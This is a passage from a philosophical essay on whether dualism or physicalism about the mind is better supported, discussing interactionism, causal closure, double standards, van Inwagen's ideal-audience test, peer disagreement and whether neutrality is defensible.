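A dualist can ask where physicalists got their beliefs, too. Lycan says his own faith in materialism comes from "science-worship". Philosophers who learnt physicalism from their teachers would perhaps have believed it whether or not it was true. It is harder to suspect this of the physiologists whose work on nerve cells supports closure.

### The standard for interactionists

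Koksvik (2006), in *In Defence of Interactionism*, complains that critics treat interactionism as if its defenders had to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. He thinks it is enough to show that interactionism is more likely than its rivals on the balance of probabilities. This is an easier standard than the one in a civil court, where a claim has to be more likely than not, because the most likely of several competing views can have a credence well below 0.5.

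In Koksvik's view, physicalism owes much of its popularity to the elimination of its competitors. Philosophers reject interactionism because of causal closure and epiphenomenalism because they find it incredible, which leaves physicalism. But if each objection has an 80 per cent chance of being correct, independently of the other, there is only a 64 per cent chance that both are. Someone who rejects the two views one after the other can easily overlook the 36 per cent chance that at least one objection is wrong.

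Koksvik proposes that we should accept a premise for the sake of argument only if our confidence in it is proportional to how much depends on it. He thinks a great deal depends on closure, because he regards interactionism as the only plausible form of dualism. Yet of the philosophers he quotes as relying on closure, only Papineau offers much of an argument for it.

This proposal is more useful as advice about when to ask for evidence. It doesn't indicate how probable closure is, because a premise's importance doesn't make it less likely to be true. If a physicalist rests her whole case against interactionism on closure, an interactionist can reasonably ask her to defend it, and the physicalist can cite the work on nerve cells in reply. Koksvik assumes for the sake of argument that some form of dualism is true, and wants to show only that interactionism is a live option.

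### Souls and properties

Property dualists often join physicalists in dismissing substance dualism, but Lycan argued in 2012 that they have little right to. He considered nine standard objections to substance dualism and found that five are just as serious for property dualism. For example, it is as hard to see how a non-physical property could move a muscle as it is to see how a non-physical mind could. The other four objections are that souls explain nothing, that the mind depends on the brain, that nothing pairs a particular soul with a particular body, and that souls could not have evolved. Lycan thinks these count slightly more against substance dualism than against property dualism.

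Lycan adds two objections that apply only to property dualists, who do without souls. The first is that it would be strange for a wholly physical brain to have non-physical properties. The second is that it is hard to see how such a brain could be aware of them. He personally thinks these two objections outweigh the other four, but he concludes only that property dualism is "perhaps a little better off".

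Substance dualism may look worse than property dualism partly because people compare the wrong pairs of views. Many property dualists are epiphenomenalists, who think the mind has no effect on the body and so can accept everything physiologists find. Most substance dualists are interactionists, whose view physiological findings could contradict. But someone could believe in a soul that has no effects on the body, or in non-physical properties that move muscles. If we compare two views on which the mind affects the body, or two on which it doesn't, physiology gives us little reason to prefer property dualism to substance dualism.

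But Lycan probably underrates neural dependence, which counts much more against substance dualism than against property dualism. Substance dualists also claim more than property dualists do, since a soul would presumably have non-physical properties of its own. These are good reasons to give substance dualism a lower credence, but they don't justify laughing at it while treating property dualism as respectable.

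### A test for a double standard

Someone can reach different verdicts on two arguments without having a double standard, because she may have found one conclusion less likely to begin with, or one set of premises less convincing. To test for a double standard, we should compare two arguments of the same kind whose conclusions she would have considered equally likely beforehand and whose premises are equally well supported. If she still accepts one and rejects the other, she should be able to point to a relevant difference.

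Hilary Putnam imagined a community of super-Spartans, who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it, and many philosophers took this to refute behaviourism. The zombie argument looks very similar, since it imagines creatures that behave as if they were in pain but feel none. A physicalist who accepts Putnam's argument and rejects the zombie argument may seem to be applying a double standard.

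But Lycan, discussing a similar objection to the Lewis–Armstrong argument, distinguishes two kinds of theory. Some theories are offered as accounts of what "pain" means, and an imaginary case can refute one of these if the case can be described without contradiction. Place and Smart offered theirs as a discovery about what pain is, like the discovery that lightning is an electrical discharge. Being able to imagine that a discovery is false doesn't refute it. To use zombies against this kind of physicalism, a dualist needs a further argument that zombies are really possible. Gettier's cases didn't need such an argument because his target was a definition.

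Dualists can fail the test as well. Meixner defends an argument that goes back to Descartes:

1. Some mental event could conceivably exist without anything physical.
2. No physical event could conceivably exist without anything physical.
3. So some mental event is not physical.

A chemist in 1770 might know of the gas we call hydrogen but not that water contains it. He could conceive of water without hydrogen. If he also thought that no liquid containing hydrogen could conceivably exist without it, he would conclude that water contains none. His second premise would be false, because water is a liquid containing hydrogen and he would already have conceived of it without any. A physicalist will say that Meixner makes the same mistake about pain. Meixner answers that nothing physical could conceivably be non-physical, but the chemist could have said something similar about hydrogen. Dualists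 usually claim that the cases differ because water can be unlike the way it appears, whereas there is nothing more to a pain than how it feels. They need to defend that claim before they can use the argument.

Jackson's argument against himself can also be reversed. An interactionist can argue that the knowledge argument is sound and that experiences have physical effects, so the physical world is not causally closed. This argument is as valid as Jackson's. Someone who gave closure and the knowledge argument the same credence, on equally good evidence, would have no reason to prefer either version. To prefer Jackson's, she would have to explain why closure is more secure.

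Lycan once tried something like this test on himself by playing a committed dualist as energetically as he could for a seminar. He came to think that the objections he used to cite as fatal shouldn't much impress anyone who is already a dualist. But he was judging them from a dualist's starting point, and someone who began neutral between dualism and physicalism should still be impressed by some of them.

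## Whether a failure to persuade supports neutrality

Philosophers have argued about dualism for centuries, and most of those who join in keep the view they came with. An onlooker might conclude that a reasonable person should favour neither side. The inference runs roughly as follows:

1. Neither dualists nor physicalists have convinced the other side.
2. If the evidence favoured one side, informed and reasonable people on the other side would have changed their minds.
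3. So the evidence favours neither side.
4. When the evidence favours neither of two views, a reasonable person favours neither.
5. So a reasonable person is neutral between dualism and physicalism.

Premise 1 is close to true. Jackson gave up dualism, but conversions like his are rare. Premise 2 is much weaker. Suppose a dualist gives a physicalist, whose credence in her view is 0.95, evidence that is five times as probable if dualism is true as if physicalism is true. If these are the only options, her credence in physicalism should fall to 0.79. She is still a physicalist, so the dualist has failed to persuade her, even though his evidence was good and she responded to it correctly. People also keep their views out of pride, or because they haven't read the other side's work, or because they demand a proof from their opponents, as Lycan used to.

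Premise 4 has a different fault. Evidence that is equally probable on both views gives no one a reason to change their confidence in either, so someone who started at 0.8 should stay at 0.8. The conclusion follows only if we add that everyone should have started out neutral, and the stalemate doesn't support that.

A defender of neutrality could repair the inference by replacing real opponents with an ideal audience that is neither stubborn nor badly informed. Or she could argue that disagreement between capable people is evidence that either of them may be mistaken.

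### Converting an ideal audience

Peter van Inwagen developed a test of this kind while writing about the argument from evil, according to which a good and all-powerful God would not allow evil to exist. In *The Problem of Evil*, van Inwagen (2005) imagines an atheist and a theist debating in front of agnostics. Everyone there is highly intelligent, rational, well informed and tireless. The agnostics want the truth and don't care which side has it. The debaters don't try to convince each other. In a 2006 book, van Inwagen turned this into a general test, by which an argument succeeds if someone could use it in such a debate to make the neutral audience believe its conclusion.

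Van Inwagen meant this to be a lenient test. *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure* (Fischer and Tognazzini 2007) describes two stricter tests that he rejected. One requires a knockdown argument from indisputable premises. The other requires an argument that would convert a determined opponent, and van Inwagen doubts that any argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion could do that. If he is right, we can learn almost nothing about dualism in particular from dualists' failure to convert physicalists.

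But van Inwagen thinks that no argument for a substantive philosophical thesis passes his test either. According to Hanna (2014), in *Philosophical success*, his reason is that if an argument did pass, more philosophers would probably accept its conclusion than now accept any substantive thesis. Ballantyne (2013), in *Knockdown Arguments*, points out that this kind of pessimism seems to conflict with how philosophers write, since they often present their conclusions as proven.

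In a debate about the mind before an audience of agnostics, a physicalist responding to the zombie argument only has to stop the audience from becoming dualists, not prove physicalism. Explaining how zombies could seem possible without being possible might be enough. When the physicalist presents the causal argument, the dualist only has to make it credible that experiences have no effects, or that physiologists have missed something. If both defences work, the agnostics will remain agnostic. This doesn't show that the evidence is balanced, because they were agnostic to begin with and the rules put the whole burden on whoever wanted to change their minds. An equally intelligent audience of physicalists might have heard the same speeches and remained physicalists.

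Under this test, an argument also gets no credit for partial persuasion. Suppose an argument would raise a neutral agnostic's credence from 0.5 to 0.65, but she needs 0.9 to believe the conclusion. The argument fails the test, yet four independent arguments of that strength would together raise her credence to 0.92. Fischer and Tognazzini suggest counting an argument as successful, at least to some degree, if it makes a neutral agnostic more inclined to accept the conclusion.

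Hanna has a related complaint, that van Inwagen never settles how much evidence the audience should require. The standard could be that the conclusion is more likely true than not, that it is substantially more likely, or that nobody could reasonably doubt it. An argument that raises the audience's credence to 0.65 meets only the lowest standard. Van Inwagen often compares his agnostics to a criminal jury, which suggests he has the highest standard in mind. Hanna replies that a jury also has to decide whether to hold someone criminally liable, which can send that person to prison, while the agnostics only have to decide what to believe.

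Sarah McGrath and Thomas Kelly object that the idea of an ideal agnostic is incoherent when an argument is as good as an argument can be. An ideally rational person would presumably have accepted such an argument already, so she couldn't come to the debate as an agnostic. Hu's *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?* defends van Inwagen's definition against this objection. But nobody claims that the zombie argument or the causal argument is that good, so the objection matters little here.

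Every philosophical argument fails van Inwagen's test, so we could either suspend judgement about everything in philosophy or conclude that the test is too hard. Fischer and Tognazzini are puzzled that he rejects stricter tests because nothing could pass them, then adopts another that nothing passes. We can't use a test that every argument fails to judge whether the arguments for dualism are any worse than the arguments for physicalism. Alexander adds that if no argument succeeds, everyone who is agnostic about a philosophical thesis should stay agnostic for ever.

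If we suspended judgement about every substantive thesis, we would also have to suspend judgement about the thesis that we ought to. Hanna similarly points out that an argument for a demanding standard will probably fail to meet that standard. Van Inwagen may still be right that no argument, including his own argument for this claim, would convert the audience in the debating hall. But then nobody can use the test to show that people who aren't neutral are unreasonable.

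Van Inwagen doesn't use his test this way. Hanna quotes an earlier essay in which he says of some of his own controversial beliefs, "I am confident that I am right." He suggests there that people sometimes have an insight into a question that others lack. The obvious problem is that his opponents can claim an insight too. Still, he thinks that a person can have good grounds for a belief without being able to convert a neutral audience to it.

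### When well-informed people disagree

A better case for neutrality starts from an example that David Christensen published in 2007. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. The first friend should become much less confident in her answer and think it about as likely that her friend is right. Adam Elga defended a general rule of this kind in the same year. If you thought beforehand that you and another person would be equally likely to be right in a disagreement, you should give both opinions equal weight when you disagree.

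Suppose Ana has a credence of 0.8 in physicalism and Ben has a credence of 0.2, and each regards the other as equally well informed and equally good at philosophy. If they give both opinions equal weight by averaging them, they both end up at 0.5, so in this case the stalemate does seem to lead to neutrality.

This happens only because their opinions were equally far from the middle. If Ana had been at 0.9 and Ben at 0.4, they would have met at 0.65 and both would favour physicalism. If a third philosopher with a credence of 0.8 had joined them at their original credences, the average would have been 0.6. Giving weight to other people's opinions moves someone towards those opinions, which may or may not be on the other side of neutral.

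Averaging can also be a mistake when people have different evidence. Suppose Ana and Ben both start with a credence of 0.2 in physicalism. Ana then reads about physiological evidence that is sixteen times as probable if physicalism is true as if it is false, and her credence rises to 0.8. Ben reads nothing relevant, so his stays at 0.2. Once Ana tells him what she has read, he should raise his credence to 0.8, and she has no reason to change hers.

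Kelly takes a different view of people who share their evidence. As Schwitzgebel (2013) reports in *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind*, Kelly argued in 2005 that someone may disregard a peer's dissent if she has thoroughly scrutinised the evidence and arguments behind it. She should believe what the evidence supports. If it supports a credence of 0.8 in physicalism, Ana has read it correctly and Ben has made a mistake, which doesn't make the evidence any weaker. Ben will say that he read it correctly, and Kelly can fairly reply that saying so doesn't make it true. But this reply doesn't help Ana find out which of them made the mistake.

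Schwitzgebel objects that no philosopher of mind meets Kelly's condition, because the field is too large. A philosopher may know the story of Mary and have a favourite reply to it, but unless she specialises in the subject, she won't have read every criticism of that reply. Some of her peers will hold views based on arguments she has never considered.

Elga's rule also allows another way of resisting a peer. If one of Christensen's friends had announced a share larger than the whole bill, the other could reasonably have concluded that the friend had made a mistake. Likewise, a physicalist might treat someone's dualism as a sign of poor judgement on this topic. Schwitzgebel finds this fairly reasonable but thinks the disagreement should still be given some weight. Suppose Ana thinks she is the better judge in 70 per cent of disagreements like this one. If she weights the two opinions accordingly,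 her confidence in physicalism becomes 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.62. She still favours physicalism, but less than before. Horgan and Potrc similarly hold that someone can respond to a peer by believing a claim less strongly without giving it up.

Ana needs some reason for the figure of 70 per cent beyond the fact that Ben is a dualist. The friends in the restaurant can check their sums with a calculator and learn over many dinners who makes fewer mistakes. There is no comparable way to check answers to the mind-body problem, so Ana and Ben have no such record to compare. Without one, it is hard for her to justify ranking herself above him, and hard for either of them to know that they are equals. The rule of equal weight gives clear guidance only to people who have good reason to think they are peers.

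Schwitzgebel compares philosophers of mind to experts betting on a horse race. Some have watched the horses that morning, some know how they ran in earlier races and some are good judges of jockeys. An expert who favours Horse A should become less confident if many of the others favour B or C, even if she doesn't think they are all as good as she is. This seems right, and a physicalist who is 95 per cent sure of her view should probably be less sure, given who disagrees with her. How much less depends partly on how many people disagree and how they reached their views.

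### What a majority is worth

Suppose that in the 2020 survey the 52 per cent who favoured physicalism all had a credence of 0.8 in it, the 32 per cent who favoured non-physicalism all had a credence of 0.2, and everyone else had 0.5. The average would be 0.56, so even someone who gave every philosopher equal weight would favour physicalism slightly.

We get a very different answer if we treat each opinion as a separate piece of evidence. Imagine a hundred philosophers divided as in the survey, and suppose that each of the 84 who took sides had a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. A vote of 52 to 32 would then be about 3,300 times as probable if physicalism is true as if it is false. Hardly anyone thinks the survey is such strong evidence, because philosophers don't form their opinions independently. They learn from the same teachers, read the same articles and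 hire people whose work they respect. If the hundred opinions were equivalent to only ten independent ones, with five for physicalism, three against and two undecided, the result would be only 2.25 times as probable if physicalism is true. That would raise someone's probability for physicalism from 0.5 to 0.69.

People also choose what to specialise in, which makes it risky to rely on the specialists instead. Hanna points out that in the 2009 survey, 72.8 per cent of philosophers in the main group accepted or leaned towards atheism, but 72.3 per cent of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism. Perhaps the specialists know the arguments better, or perhaps theists are more likely to take up the subject. The same doubt could arise about consciousness, since someone who thinks physicalists have already solved the problem has less reason to specialise in it.

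Schwitzgebel points out that physicalism was a minority view for most of its history and became the orthodoxy within a generation, in the 1950s and 1960s. He says it is too early to know whether this was progress or a swing of the pendulum. If Papineau is right that new evidence from physiology caused the change, it was progress, but the fact that most philosophers now accept physicalism adds no support beyond that evidence.

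Robert Koons and George Bealer, who edited a collection of papers against materialism, instead list fifty major philosophers, active in the sixty or so years before the book came out, who either rejected materialism or had serious and specific doubts about it. The list includes Bertrand Russell, Kurt Gödel, Saul Kripke, Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit, and Koons and Bealer report that everyone on it who was still alive agreed to be included. They conclude that materialism never dominated among philosophers of this quality.

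The list is good evidence that doubts about physicalism are not confined to religious or badly informed people, but it is much weaker evidence about which view is true. Koons and Bealer chose the philosophers for their doubts and gave no matching list of materialists, so readers cannot tell what proportion of great philosophers shared those doubts. Doubting materialism is also different from accepting dualism. The list includes Searle, who expects biologists to explain consciousness much as they explained life, and McGinn, who thinks consciousness has a natural explanation that human beings may never find. Some of the others accept that the physical facts necessitate the mental facts, which makes them physicalists in the sense used here.

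Koons and Bealer count the view that the debate ends in a draw as a form of anti-materialism. By that rule, everyone who becomes neutral adds to the case against materialism. A physicalist could just as easily count the same people as anti-dualists.

### Suspending judgement and dividing credence

Someone who decides to favour neither side still has to settle what that involves, since suspending judgement is different from giving both views the same credence.

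A woman about to toss a coin she knows to be fair has a credence of 0.5 in heads, and it would stay there even if the last ten tosses had all been heads. If the coin is bent and she has no idea how the bend affects it, she may also say 0.5, but ten heads in a row should make her expect an eleventh. A person who suspends judgement about dualism is usually more like the woman with the bent coin. Her 0.5, if she has a number at all, reflects how little she knows, and a modest amount of new evidence should change it a lot.

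A person can also suspend judgement without being neutral. Someone with a credence of 0.65 in physicalism may think this too low for belief and much too high for disbelief. She has suspended judgement about physicalism, but she favours it over dualism.

Even division has a further problem, which is that dualism and physicalism aren't the only views. If someone divides her credence equally between all the views on a list, the result depends on the list:

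| Views on the list | Dualism | Physicalism |
|---|---|---|
| Dualism and physicalism | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Substance dualism, property dualism and physicalism | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Dualism, physicalism, idealism and neutral monism | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The five options in the PhilPapers question on consciousness | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Physicalism gets 0.60 in the last row because three of the five options (functionalism, eliminativism and the identity theory) are versions of it. Nobody can follow all the rows at once, even though each seems to treat the options evenly. Someone who is neutral between dualism and its denial gives dualism 0.5, but would have to give it 0.25 to be neutral between Huemer's four views. Schwitzgebel makes fun of fine divisions by imagining an "Incredibly Awesome Theory" whose rival is the same theory with a minor plausible twist.

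A person could avoid choosing a list by giving dualism and physicalism a probability of 0.4 each and leaving 0.2 for everything else. This is coherent and favours neither view. But she would need a reason to think the two equally probable, and having no opinion about them doesn't give her one, because it is equally compatible with every row of the table.

### Schwitzgebel, Balog and Lycan on the stalemate

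Philosophers who see the dispute as a stalemate have responded in very different ways. Schwitzgebel argues that every detailed theory of the mind is bizarre, meaning that most people without special training confidently believe it is false. A physicalist, for example, has to say which creatures can feel pain. If pain requires a brain like ours, an alien with a different interior feels none, even if it screams and writes about its suffering. If pain only requires the right causes and effects, a suitable arrangement of beer cans and wire could feel it. If someone is in pain when she is in the state that normally has those causes and effects in her species, whether she is in pain could depend on what happens to other members of the species.

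A dualist who believes in souls has to say which things have them. If only human beings do, and experience requires a soul, then dogs feel no pain. If everything has a soul, so does a hydrogen ion. If the line falls somewhere in between, it might separate toads from frogs, which are too similar for only one of them to have souls. Souls might instead come in degrees, but it is difficult to understand what it would mean for a frog to have half a soul.

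Schwitzgebel also argues that none of these views compels belief, because experts disagree, there is no "conscious-ometer" that could settle whether a frog has experiences, and we know too little about the universe to be sure how minds fit into it. He calls his position "crazyism", the view that something bizarre must be true about the mind but we are not compelled to believe any particular bizarre thing.

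If Schwitzgebel is right, a physicalist can't dismiss dualism just for being strange. But his crazyism doesn't require neutrality. He says that none of the broad views deserves a credence much above 0.5, which allows someone to give physicalism 0.5 and dualism 0.15. He even encourages readers to choose a favourite and to distribute their credences unequally.

One of his arguments proves less than he suggests. He asks the reader to imagine defending her favourite view for six hours against Chalmers, Dennett, Kripke and Ned Block, who are helped by Kant, Hume, Aristotle and others. If she doesn't expect to win, she may want to admit that her grounds are not very compelling. But most people would also struggle to defend the existence of the external world for six hours against Hume, and they have excellent grounds for believing in it, so failing to persuade better philosophers doesn't show that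 one's grounds are weak.

Balog, in *The Rise and Fall of the Mind-Body Problem*, describes an impasse over what we can conceive. Dualists argue that zombies are conceivable and therefore possible. Physicalists can make the same argument for what Keith Frankish calls anti-zombies, purely physical creatures that are conscious. If an anti-zombie with the same physical make-up as a human being is possible, then that make-up is enough for consciousness, and zombies are impossible. So if everything conceivable were possible, zombies and anti-zombies could not both be conceivable. Dualists reply that we can't really conceive of anti-zombies. Physicalists reply that we can conceive of both, and that it is a mistake to infer that something is possible because it is conceivable.

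Balog thinks that each side can defend itself by its own standards and that no neutral principle will decide between them. Observation won't help either if the dualist accepts causal closure.

But the impasse she describes covers only a small part of the dispute. She sets aside idealism, panpsychism, substance dualism and epiphenomenalism as implausible or unsupported, and interactionism because nobody has found evidence for it. The only dualists left are those who think that a pain and a brain state are each sufficient to cause a wince. She then assumes, for the sake of argument, that this view and physicalism are equally good. But one view can be better than another even if neither side can refute the other. Palaeontologists can't refute Gosse's claim that God created the Earth with fossils already in place, but they are right to think it very improbable.

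Balog proposes that both views are true, not that we should stay neutral between them. On her proposal, dualists and physicalists mean different things by "property" and "necessity" and so describe one reality in two ways. In a simple example from W. V. Quine, we swap the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a theory of electrons, and the new theory seems to contradict the old one but has the same meaning. Balog admits that no such swap would turn dualism into physicalism. She therefore has to claim that the world has no built-in structure that one description could fit better than the other. She acknowledges that many philosophers will reject this claim. Those who do have no reason to accept that both views are true.

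Lycan remains a physicalist, although he no longer thinks that the arguments favour physicalism. Daly, in *Persistent Philosophical Disagreement*, names him and van Inwagen as staunch pessimists about what philosophers can establish. Someone in Lycan's position could correctly say that arguments which cancel out give him no reason to change his initial credence, but a lifelong dualist could say the same. Lycan also needs a reason for having started where he did. If his faith in science rests on what physiologists have found about nerve cells, he has some evidence for physicalism, at least against interactionists. If it rests on nothing, his being a physicalist gives nobody else a reason to become one.

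### When neutrality needs a defence

A person who has never thought about dualism doesn't need an argument for having no opinion. Nor does someone who has read a little and says she can't decide, since she is only reporting her own state of mind. But someone who says that every reasonable person should favour neither side is making a much bigger claim, about the whole body of evidence, and has to explain, for example, why the physiology of nerve cells doesn't make interactionism less probable than physicalism.

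Philosophers also disagree about how to respond to disagreement. Elga and Kelly are both experts on the subject, and each knows the other's arguments, so if disagreement between peers always required neutrality, we would have to be neutral about that requirement too. Elga has replied that a rule for responding to disagreement must make an exception for itself, because otherwise following it would sometimes mean abandoning it. Someone who isn't convinced by this could divide her confidence between the two rules. If equal weight would put Ana's confidence in physicalism at 0.5, Kelly's view would leave it at 0.8, and she thinks each view equally likely to be correct, a rough compromise is 0.65, so even partial doubt about equal weight leaves her favouring physicalism.

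The defender of dualism on LessWrong said only that the view was less obviously false than people made out, which could be true even if dualism deserved a credence of 0.2. Neutrality is a stronger claim and so harder to defend. A person who gives dualism and physicalism equal credence has chosen a particular ratio, and she can't justify it by pointing out that nobody has persuaded her, any more than a physicalist could justify a ratio of four to one that way.
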